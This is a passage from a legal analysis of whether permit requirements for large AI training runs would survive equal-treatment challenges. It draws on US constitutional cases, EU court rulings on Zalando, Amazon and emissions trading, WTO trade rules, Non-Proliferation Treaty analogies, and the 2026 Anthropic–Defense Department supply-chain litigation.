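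*Hodel v. Indiana* (1981) is the most useful precedent for a government that regulates by place. Congress had required coal companies to restore prime farmland after mining it, and a trial judge ruled that this was unfair to the Midwest, which has much of that land. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that uneven geographic effects alone do not make a law arbitrary. An approval rule triggered by large computing clusters would have similarly uneven effects. A law that singled out Texas by name would go further than the mining law, but the Court let Congress set different terms for different regions in a 1950 case about sugar quotas.

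Two federal appeals courts have since refused to apply *Shelby County* to laws about commerce. In 2013 the Third Circuit rejected New Jersey's challenge to a federal law against sports betting that exempted Nevada. The law at issue in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided by the D.C. Circuit, is closer to an approval scheme. The Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, but lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waive that ban for California alone. Ohio and 16 other states argued that this violated equal sovereignty, and the court ruled against them. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision, although in 2025 it reversed a separate part about whether fuel producers could sue.

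The states had a better claim in *Ohio* than a developer would have, because the Clean Air Act restricts what state governments may regulate. If Congress may give California a regulatory power that it denies to Ohio, it can probably require approval from companies in Texas but not from those in Ohio. A challenge filed in Texas could still succeed, because the appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which neither ruling binds, and the language about equal sovereignty in *Shelby County* is broad enough for a sympathetic court to extend.

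### The claims a developer could bring

The Constitution gives companies several protections of their own. The table shows what a developer would have to prove under each and how its claim would probably fare.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Leading case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | No conceivable legitimate reason supports the distinction | *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) | The developer loses |
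| "Class of one" | Officials deliberately treated it worse than a nearly identical company, for no rational reason | *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) | It usually loses |
| Bill of attainder | A statute singles it out and punishes it without a trial | *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) | It loses unless the burden amounts to punishment |
| First Amendment: permit | Training is protected expression, and the permit scheme lacks adequate limits | *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) | It probably loses if the criteria concern security |
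| First Amendment: retaliation | Officials acted because of what it said | *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) | It can win with evidence of motive |

### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply the same standard to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment. Companies count as persons for this purpose. Courts strictly review laws that distinguish by race and a few other characteristics, which do not include company size or location. For ordinary economic laws, judges use rational-basis review and ask only whether the distinction could serve some legitimate purpose.

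*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how lenient rational-basis review is. Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription but let shops sell ready-made glasses. The Supreme Court thought the law might be wasteful in many cases but upheld it, because a legislature may address one part of a problem at a time.

*FCC v. Beach Communications* concerned a kind of prior approval. Federal law required cable operators to get a franchise, or permission from a local authority. The law exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership and did not cross public land. A company that served similar buildings with different owners needed a franchise and argued that the distinction made no sense. The Court upheld the rule, holding that a challenger must disprove every conceivable justification and that lawmakers may act on "rational speculation"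 without evidence.

Suppose Congress required approval from developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that spent $1.05 billion would have to apply, while the start-up in the earlier example, with $700 million, would not. Congress could justify the threshold by saying that the new authority had few inspectors and should begin with the largest developers. A court would not require proof that the larger company was more dangerous. It would probably accept the $500 million revenue threshold in state law for the same reason.

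In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of approval rules for AI, Mark and Scher (2025) likewise conclude that restrictions on releasing models are unlikely to raise equal protection problems. They expect more trouble from administrative law. Courts are reluctant to find sweeping powers in old statutes, so Congress would have to pass a new one, and the usual procedures for making regulations may be too slow for AI.

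Governments occasionally lose under this lenient test. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for hospitals or fraternity houses. The Supreme Court found that the requirement rested on irrational prejudice. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit struck down a Louisiana rule that stopped monks from selling caskets without a funeral director's licence, because its only apparent purpose was to protect funeral homes from competition. Other appeals courts accept such protection as a legitimate aim. An AI rule that served only to shield established developers would be vulnerable in the Fifth Circuit, but that objection would hardly apply to a rule that covers only the largest developers.

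A state law that requires approval only in certain parts of the state faces the same easy test. In *Salsburg v. Maryland* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a rule of evidence that applied to gambling cases in only some counties, and explained that equal protection concerns people rather than areas. State constitutions can be stricter. The Texas constitution restricts "local or special" laws, so a Texas statute that required approval in three named counties might fail in state court even if it satisfied the federal Constitution.

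### A class of one

A developer can claim unequal treatment even if it does not belong to a recognisable group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech*, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her lawsuit proceed because she alleged that officials had treated her differently on purpose and without any rational reason.

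An AI company would struggle to find a comparison as close as houses on one street, which need much the same water pipe. Two laboratories differ in their models, staff and security, and each difference gives officials a possible reason to treat them differently. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court held that public employees cannot bring such claims against the government as their employer. It also suggested that the theory fits poorly wherever officials have to make individual judgements. A regulator would make such judgements when deciding which developers to designate.

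The claim would suit a more mechanical decision. If the law required approval within six weeks for any cluster with a certain security certificate, and officials made one developer with a certified cluster wait six months, they would have to give a reason. The developer could often get further with the kind of administrative review that MetLife won, because an agency must then defend its actual reasoning and cannot rely on an explanation its lawyers think of later.

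### Bills of attainder

A bill of attainder is a statute that declares a particular person guilty and inflicts punishment without a trial. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass one. In *Katzenbach*, the Supreme Court held that South Carolina could not invoke this protection because it belongs to individuals and private groups. Lower courts have applied the protection to companies or assumed that it covers them.

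A statute that names someone is not necessarily an unconstitutional punishment. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law placing his papers and tapes in government custody. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, the Supreme Court called him "a legitimate class of one" because he was the only former president whose papers faced an imminent risk of destruction. To decide whether a law punishes, the Court asked whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislature meant to punish.

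Technology companies have failed this test repeatedly:

- **Kaspersky.** Congress barred federal agencies from using the Russian company's security software. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit found that the ban protected government networks from a supplier exposed to pressure from the Russian state.
- **Huawei.** Congress barred agencies from buying the Chinese company's equipment and from dealing with contractors that relied on it. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas ruled that this was not punishment, since Huawei could still sell to private customers.
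- **TikTok.** Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores. The D.C. Circuit held in 2024 that this was not an attainder. The owner could avoid the ban by selling, and the law aimed to prevent future harm.

The government can lose these challenges, as New York State did against Consolidated Edison, an electricity company. After a leak shut the company's Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor in 2000, the state legislature declared in a law that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from charging customers for the cost of the outage. The Second Circuit struck down the law in 2002 as a bill of attainder, because the legislature had pronounced one company guilty and made it pay.

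Suppose Congress passed a law that made only OpenAI get approval before training, and cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If the law required better containment and ended once inspectors confirmed the improvements, a court would probably consider it preventive. If it listed OpenAI's misconduct and barred the company from training for five years regardless of any fixes it made, it would look much more like the New York law. OpenAI would also ask why Congress had left out Anthropic and the other developers with similar incidents. Kaspersky, by contrast, had ties to Russia that set it apart from most suppliers.

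The clause applies only to legislation. A company that a regulator designates under a general statute would have to bring a different claim.

### Permission and the First Amendment

The First Amendment could make courts less lenient, but only if training a model counts as speech. A requirement to get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, one of the restrictions that judges distrust most.

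Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The main precedent on software is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician objected to needing a government licence to publish an encryption program. A district judge held that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling. The panel had also limited its reasoning to code that people write for other people to read. That reasoning fits model weights poorly, because they are billions of numbers that a training run produces and nobody reads.

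A developer would argue that it expresses its values when it chooses what to train on and how the model should respond. That argument is more convincing for decisions about a chatbot's political answers than for the use of 50,000 chips. A court could accept that some of the work is expressive and still uphold a rule aimed at the work's physical dangers.

The government may sometimes require a permit even for plainly protected activity. Chicago required one for any event of more than 50 people in its parks, including political rallies. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* because the grounds for refusal did not depend on what anyone would say and organisers could appeal to a court. An AI authority that judged only security and containment, by published criteria and within a deadline, would be in a similar position. If it could refuse approval because a model's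 answers were too left-wing, courts would probably strike down the scheme.

Mark and Scher similarly call approval for models an administrative prior restraint that courts would probably allow. They think secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because publishing research is a familiar form of speech and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

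The First Amendment also limits how a law may select the speakers it burdens. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers had to pay, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983, partly because it fell on so few. A size test for developers could therefore face the same objection if courts treated training as a form of publishing. The newspaper case would not apply if courts took the ordinary view that training is an industrial activity.

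In its January 2025 TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld the law. It accepted that the huge amount of personal data the app held and its exposure to the Chinese government justified special treatment, but stressed that the decision was narrow. A law that singled out one American developer would need a comparable explanation.

### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

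A company can also win a First Amendment case by proving that officials acted to punish its speech, even if the same action would have been lawful for another reason. Two courts disagreed about this in 2026 after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing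 any business with it.

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the department was using it, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's opaque AI model.

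The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The court held that acting on that ground was unlawful retaliation. The department also undermined its case by continuing to negotiate for a contract after the designation and telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a hearing before it acted, and that Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond the statute.

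On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges held, two to one, that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the ruling meant a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, which she did not think Congress had intended.

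The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit also excused the department's failure to follow the required procedure before the exclusion because it found the error harmless. The two courts also read the government's motive differently. Lin saw punishment for criticism, while the Washington majority saw a failed negotiation. Lin's reading is more persuasive for the wider measures, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business, because the government was trying to keep buying from Anthropic at the same time. The majority's explanation fits fairly well with the department's own decision to stop using Claude.

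For now, the California injunction still blocks the broader restrictions, while the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to the rehearing, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

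These cases concern the government as a customer, and a customer may usually choose its suppliers. A training permit would restrict what a company does with its own computers, so officials could not defend a refusal as merely declining to sign a contract. But they could misuse a permit in the way Henderson feared, for example by approving every application except one from a company that had refused a military contract. Lin's ruling suggests that emails, speeches and social media posts could then be evidence against the government.

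Even a developer with a strong case may wait too long for a ruling. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing military needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges agreed to expedite the case but did not decide it until September, 200 days after Anthropic filed it. A developer with 50,000 chips idle for that long would lose about $480 million at $2 per chip-hour. To treat applicants fairly, an approval law would need to give them a faster way to challenge decisions in court.

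### Approval rules made by a state

States face an extra limit because courts read the commerce clause as implicitly banning state laws that discriminate against business from other states. To defend such a law, a state must show that it has a legitimate local purpose and no less discriminatory way to achieve it, which states rarely manage.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the leading modern case. California banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers in states such as Iowa would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court still rejected the challenge, because the rule applied equally to Californian farmers and a state law is not invalid just because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

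A California rule that required approval for large training runs on chips in the state would therefore be fairly safe from equal-treatment challenges, provided that it treated a Texas company's run like a California company's. The state could not exempt developers headquartered in California or offer them faster approval just because they were local.

A size test can discriminate against out-of-state companies without mentioning any state. Massachusetts once let wineries that made up to 30,000 gallons a year sell to customers in more ways than larger wineries could. All Massachusetts wineries fell below the limit, and in 2010 the First Circuit struck the law down because it had the purpose and effect of favouring them. If Illinois set its spending threshold just above the budget of its largest local developer, it would invite the same challenge.

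An equal-treatment challenge would not succeed merely because every developer covered was from out of state. Maryland once barred oil refiners from running petrol stations in the state. It had no refiners of its own, so the burden fell entirely on outsiders. The Supreme Court still upheld the law in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), because other out-of-state companies could run stations and compete on equal terms. New York could likewise adopt a $1 billion research threshold even if all the developers above it were Californian, as long as the state had not chosen the number to protect a local rival.

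California's power over training in other states is less certain. After *Ross*, it could probably ban in-state sales of models whose developers had ignored certain security standards, wherever the developers trained them. It would have a weaker case for an outright ban on training in Texas by a Texas company that sells nothing in California. *Ross* did not abolish the limits on a state's power over conduct outside its borders, and it left open some challenges to laws whose burdens on trade clearly exceed their local benefits.

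Congress could remove these limits by authorising states to discriminate against outside business, or tighten them by overriding state AI laws altogether. The president cannot override those laws by executive order, but in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. A state that adopted prior approval could therefore expect a lawsuit from the federal government as well as from developers.

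### Three imagined statutes

Suppose Congress is choosing among three versions of a law that requires a permit for training runs above 10^26 operations. One applies only to OpenAI, another only to runs in Texas and Virginia, and the third to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The law that names OpenAI carries the most legal risk. It would have to survive an attainder claim, and any hostile remark by a sponsor could support both that claim and a retaliation claim. The Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok rulings show that such laws often survive, but all three concerned foreign companies and national security. Congress could improve the law's chances by making detailed findings about OpenAI's containment failures, explaining why other developers with similar records did not need the same treatment, and ending the approval requirement once the company had fixed the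 failures. Those provisions would come close to a general standard that Congress could apply to every developer.

The law that names two states is safer, though it would probably attract more lawsuits than their chances of success justify. Under *Hodel v. Indiana*, developers would lose an ordinary equal protection claim. Texas and Virginia would argue that the law violates equal sovereignty, and on current law they should lose too, because the duty falls on companies and the law rests on the commerce power. But the Supreme Court might extend *Shelby County*. Congress could largely avoid that risk by covering any state with more than a certain amount of AI computing capacity, measured each year, instead of naming two states.

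The $1 billion spending test is the safest. It names nobody and leaves the states alone, and a court would need only a conceivable reason to uphold it, such as the limited number of inspectors. The main risk is that a court might treat training as speech and compare the threshold to Minnesota's tax on a few newspapers. That seems unlikely for a permit about locks, networks and off switches, and the same court would scrutinise a law that named one developer even more closely. A challenge to the spending test is more likely to succeed against a particular refusal than against the statute, for instance if officials ignored their own criteria or turned down a company that had criticised them.

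## Equal-treatment challenges in EU law and between countries

EU law gives a developer a more direct argument against unequal treatment than American law does. Under the principle of equal treatment, now in Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU lawmakers may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. An American court will accept any conceivable reason for an ordinary economic law, whereas EU lawmakers have to show the court which criteria they used. Even so, the companies lost all three of the cases most relevant to AI.

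A government has to treat foreign developers equally only as far as it has promised to in a treaty, because no general principle of equal treatment governs relations between countries. Some treaties deliberately give countries unequal duties.

### Emissions permits for steel but not aluminium

The EU's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, required a kind of prior approval. A steelworks or paper mill needed a permit to emit greenhouse gases, which the authorities granted if they were satisfied that the operator could monitor and report its emissions. Each year the operator had to surrender allowances equal to its emissions, and buy more if it didn't have enough. The scheme did not cover the chemical industry or non-ferrous metals such as aluminium.

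Arcelor and other steel companies objected in France, whose highest administrative court referred the question to the European Court of Justice. In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), the judges asked whether the industries were comparable, whether steel was worse off, and whether the EU had a good reason for the difference.

The judges found the industries comparable because the law aimed to limit climate change, and all greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to it. The amount each industry emitted was not essential to the comparison, and competition between steel and aluminium was not decisive. The EU institutions argued that steel was no worse off, since other industries would have to cut emissions by costlier means. The judges disagreed, holding that having to hold a permit and surrender allowances was a legal disadvantage even if it did not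 always cost a company money.

The steel industry lost on the last question. The judges accepted that the EU could introduce a new and complex system step by step. Including the chemical industry would have added about 34,000 installations to the roughly 10,000 already in the scheme. Non-ferrous metals emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 174.8 million for steel.

The steel companies had two good replies. They said that just 96 installations produced nearly 59% of the chemical industry's carbon dioxide, so the EU could have covered only the largest ones. The judges answered that this didn't prove the point, because the figures were for industrial sites, which might each contain several installations. The companies also noted that the scheme covered pulp and paper, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, less than non-ferrous metals did. The judges compared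 non-ferrous metals only with steel and never explained why paper was included.

The European Court of Justice set limits on the step-by-step approach. Lawmakers must choose the first group by objective criteria, based on the technical and scientific information available at the time, and must give the court enough information to check those criteria. They must also consider all the interests involved and review the coverage at reasonable intervals. The EU later extended the scheme to aluminium and much of the chemical industry, starting in 2013.

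Suppose the EU required approval for frontier training only from developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The $700 million start-up in the earlier example would be comparable to a covered rival because a thief could steal either company's weights. The rival could show a disadvantage even if the authority approved every application. The EU would then have to justify exempting the start-up, and a shortage of inspectors would be a weaker reason than it was for chemicals. Including the 34,000 chemical plants would have more than quadrupled the size of the emissions scheme, whereas covering a few more laboratories would add only a few applications a year. A court would probably uphold a temporary exemption while the authority hired staff, but the EU would need a better reason for a permanent one.

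The EU has more freedom to distinguish between non-EU countries than between its own member states. For 2012, it suspended its emissions trading scheme for flights between Europe and most other countries, but not for flights to and from Switzerland. Swiss International Air Lines sued, and in 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU does not have to treat non-EU countries equally, and that it may treat airlines differently when the difference results from where they fly. By that reasoning, the EU could require approval for models trained in Singapore but not for those trained in Canada. The ruling would not justify an EU law that required approval in Ireland but not in Sweden. Lawmakers would need an objective difference between the two countries, such as a Swedish inspection system that already did the same job.

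### Zalando and Amazon

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess the risks they create for society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission designates each platform by a formal decision. Its first list, in April 2023, included the fashion retailer Zalando and Amazon's store.

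Zalando had reported about 83 million monthly users. But it sells its own stock as well as outside sellers' goods, and only the outside sellers' part of the site counts as a platform. It estimated from the value of those sellers' sales that about 30 million people used that part. It also complained of unequal treatment because some platforms had counted visitors and others only logged-in customers.

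The General Court, which hears such cases before any appeal to the Court of Justice, ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando could not separate users who had seen outside sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) reports that the judges thought the different counting methods might mean other platforms had failed to follow the Act, but that this did not make the Act itself unfair.

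Amazon lost a similar case in November. It compared its store with several other kinds of online service, and in the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the judges rejected every comparison, including these four:

| Amazon compared its store with | Amazon's complaint | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks and search engines | They create risks that marketplaces do not, yet all have the same duties | Large marketplaces can also spread illegal content and dangerous products |
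| Smaller marketplaces | Illegal goods are more common there, yet the extra duties do not apply | A large marketplace can expose a significant part of the EU's population |
| Platforms popular in one country | They can threaten a national election with far fewer than 45 million users | They are less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole |
| Online retailers | They also sell to consumers online, yet they are exempt | Retailers publish their own information, while a marketplace may not know what its sellers post |

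The court would have rejected the user threshold only if it was arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. Amazon suggested that lawmakers should have examined each platform's effects, or at least let platforms rebut a presumption, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. The judges replied that this would have delayed the duties and taken resources the Commission needed for enforcement. Even if Amazon had checked its listings effectively so far, that would not have exempted it, because its store could still expose many people to illegal goods in future. A frontier developer that sought an exemption from prior approval because it had had no security incidents would probably be refused for the same reason.

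Amazon found the burden of proof heavier than the *Arcelor* judgment might suggest. The judges rejected several of its arguments because it offered no evidence, such as an estimate of what changing its computer systems would cost. So in practice this kind of review can be nearly as lenient as the American kind.

Courts might scrutinize a training permit more closely. The EU General Court observed that the extra duties on marketplaces did not stop them from doing business. A developer refused a permit could not carry out its training run at all, so it would have a stronger claim under the Charter's separate protection of the freedom to conduct a business.

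Both companies appealed to the Court of Justice. Zalando filed its appeal on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. The grounds listed in MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) include the user count and legal certainty but not equal treatment, so the equal-treatment part of the ruling may stand whatever the outcome. Tar (2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case, although it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission thinks the judges should not have let Amazon use its challenge to attack certain provisions of the Act. If the Commission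 succeeds, companies may find it harder to contest the duties that come with designation.

### Designation under the AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act similarly bases its class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on high-impact capabilities. Using more than 10^25 operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Providers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

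Article 52 lets a provider try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For example, a developer that spent 2×10^25 operations on an unsuccessful design could submit tests showing that the model is no better than older ones trained with a tenth of the compute. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission designated by its own decision can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons.

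A developer just above the AI Act's compute threshold might complain that a rival just below it has a more capable model. This argument should fail, because the Digital Services Act's user threshold survived a legal challenge even though companies had no right to rebut it, and the AI Act also lets the Commission designate the rival's model. A developer could have a stronger claim if the Commission designated its model, trained with 9×10^24 operations, but not a nearly identical one. Both models would be below the threshold, so the Commission would have to explain how they differed on the Act's criteria.

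Disputes over how to count training operations are also likely. Suppose a developer performed 1.4×10^25 operations on a cluster and says that 6×10^24 of them were for unrelated experiments. That would leave 8×10^24 for the model, below the threshold. If the developer had no records separating the experiments from the model's training, a court that followed the *Zalando* ruling could let the Commission count all 1.4×10^25.

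The right to rebut would be less useful if the EU used designation to trigger approval before training. The developer could offer only a forecast, and judging that forecast would require much the same evidence as judging the application itself. The right would be more useful at a second approval, between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### What trade rules require

The main treaty on trade in services is the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Only governments can bring complaints under it, so an American developer would have to persuade the US government to bring one. Under the treaty, supplying a service includes producing it, so the treaty probably applies to rules on training a model if the developer will sell access to that model abroad. A model that only the developer's own staff use is harder to describe as a traded service.

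Most-favoured-nation treatment means that a government may not treat one country's suppliers worse than another's. If the EU exempted Japanese developers from approval, it would have to exempt Indian developers of similar services. This duty applies whether or not the EU has promised to open the sector. The main exceptions are for measures a government listed in advance and for wide regional agreements, such as the one that includes Norway in the EU's single market. The EU would therefore invite a complaint if it decided who needed approval using a list of favoured countries like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule.

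National treatment means a government may not treat foreign suppliers worse than its own. It applies only in sectors the government has listed in its schedule of commitments, subject to any limits written there. The EU made commitments on computer services in the 1990s, and lawyers could dispute whether these cover access to an AI model. Old commitments can cover more than governments expected. In *US – Gambling* (2005), a case brought by Antigua, WTO judges held that an American commitment on "other recreational services" covered online betting, which the United States said it had never meant to include.

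A government that breaks either duty can rely on general exceptions, including those for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect human life, but it must not use them for unjustifiable discrimination or disguised protectionism. The United States had a legitimate moral aim in the gambling case but failed this condition because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races.

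The security exception lets a government do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the matching exception for trade in goods, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether an emergency exists.

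### Two imagined EU rules

If the EU required approval only from foreign developers that train models for sale in the EU, the rule would satisfy most-favoured-nation treatment as long as it covered every foreign country. But it would break national treatment if the EU's commitments extend to AI models. The general exceptions would hardly help, because a French model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations is as easy to steal as an American one. The EU might use the security exception against developers controlled by a hostile state during a crisis, but it could not plausibly claim an emergency in its relations with Canada and Japan.

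Now suppose that every developer needs approval to train models with more than 10^26 operations, and that 11 of the 12 developers who train such models for the EU market are foreign. This rule does not mention nationality, but GATS also forbids identical rules that tilt competition in favour of domestic suppliers. The United States would argue that models just above and just below the threshold compete for the same customers. If another 40 foreign developers and 19 European ones trained only models below the threshold, the rule would cover 11 of 51 foreign developers (22%) but only 1 of 20 European ones (5%).

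A panel might find a breach on those numbers. The EU could reply that the rule also exempts small American developers and that large runs deserve more scrutiny whoever carries them out. This defence should succeed under the general exceptions if the evidence supports the threshold. It would be much less convincing if internal emails showed that officials had doubled the threshold to spare a European company.

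This argument has already arisen in politics over the Digital Services Act. Foo, reporting on Zalando's lawsuit, described Zalando as the only European company on the Commission's list. European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle* reports that after the court upheld the designation, a Commission spokesperson told American critics that the ruling confirmed the Act did not discriminate, since it also applied to European platforms. Zalando's inclusion shows that the test does not depend on nationality, but it does not explain why lawmakers chose that threshold.

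A legal victory might not settle the matter. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing. The United States could also bypass the WTO. Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025) noted that Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that regulate or tax digital companies. That threat may matter more than the text of the treaty for an EU rule that covers mostly American developers.

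### Two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries can also agree to unequal obligations in a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other member must renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its peaceful nuclear material. The five have no such duty, though each has volunteered some sites for inspection. In return for these unequal terms, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

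Because the date is fixed, no other country can ever become a recognised nuclear power. India, which tested its first device in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. It has always refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and Pakistan and Israel have also stayed out. Yet nearly every other country joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Most governments apparently preferred five nuclear powers to thirty, particularly if the others might include their neighbours. Many still resent the slow pace of disarmament, and 122 countries voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone.

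Suppose a treaty on AI training let countries whose companies had trained a model above 10^26 operations before 2028 approve their own runs, while all others needed an international agency's permission. A government that expected to need permission would have a reason to rush through a large run before the deadline. The bargain would also be harder to accept than the nuclear non-proliferation bargain. A country can have nuclear power stations without having a bomb, but the same frontier model may be able to write software and help design a weapon. Countries that gave up training such models would want a firm guarantee of access to other countries' models, and some would not trust it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement avoids a fixed privileged class by letting any country that meets the safety standards qualify for chips.

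### Different inspections under the same duty

Some countries have also complained that the IAEA inspects them differently from others with the same legal duties. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. Checking each declared site against a standard list could not reveal such a programme, so the agency began to assess each country as a whole. Under this state-level approach, its staff work out how a country could technically obtain material for a weapon and concentrate on those routes. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore be inspected a different number of times.

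Russia led the objections between 2012 and 2014. Critics feared that officials would choose countries for closer attention for political reasons or because of intelligence from rival governments. They argued that countries with the same obligations should get the same treatment.

The agency's director general answered in reports to its board in 2013 and 2014. The agency had the same objectives in every country with the same type of agreement, he explained, and the approach gave it no new legal powers. Inspections would vary only because of six objective factors:

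- the country's safeguards agreement and what the agency had concluded under it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its own system for tracking nuclear material
- whether tools such as remote monitoring would work there
- how far it cooperated with the agency
- the agency's past experience of inspecting it

This is close to the EU principle, which also allows different treatment for different situations. It is a good answer when outsiders can check the factor being used, such as the size of a nuclear industry. Cooperation is a factor more open to abuse, because an official could excuse a delay by a friendly country and penalise the same delay by an unfriendly one.

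An AI agreement could use the same method. Every member would require approval for training runs above the same threshold and apply the same security standards. An international agency would vary its inspections according to how many chips a country had and how strong its national regulator was. A country with 500,000 advanced chips might get monthly visits, and one with 5,000 might get a visit each year. The agency could define cooperation narrowly, such as by whether a country let inspectors into a data centre on the agreed date. It would have to concentrate on chips and training runs, because inspectors cannot count secret copies of a model's weights the way they can weigh plutonium.

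This would be easier to defend as equal treatment than two permanent classes of country. But the United States and China would have the most chips and so face the most inspections, whereas the nuclear powers joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having to accept inspections. If either country refused, the other members would have to exempt it or go ahead without it.

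## Keeping the coverage rule up to date

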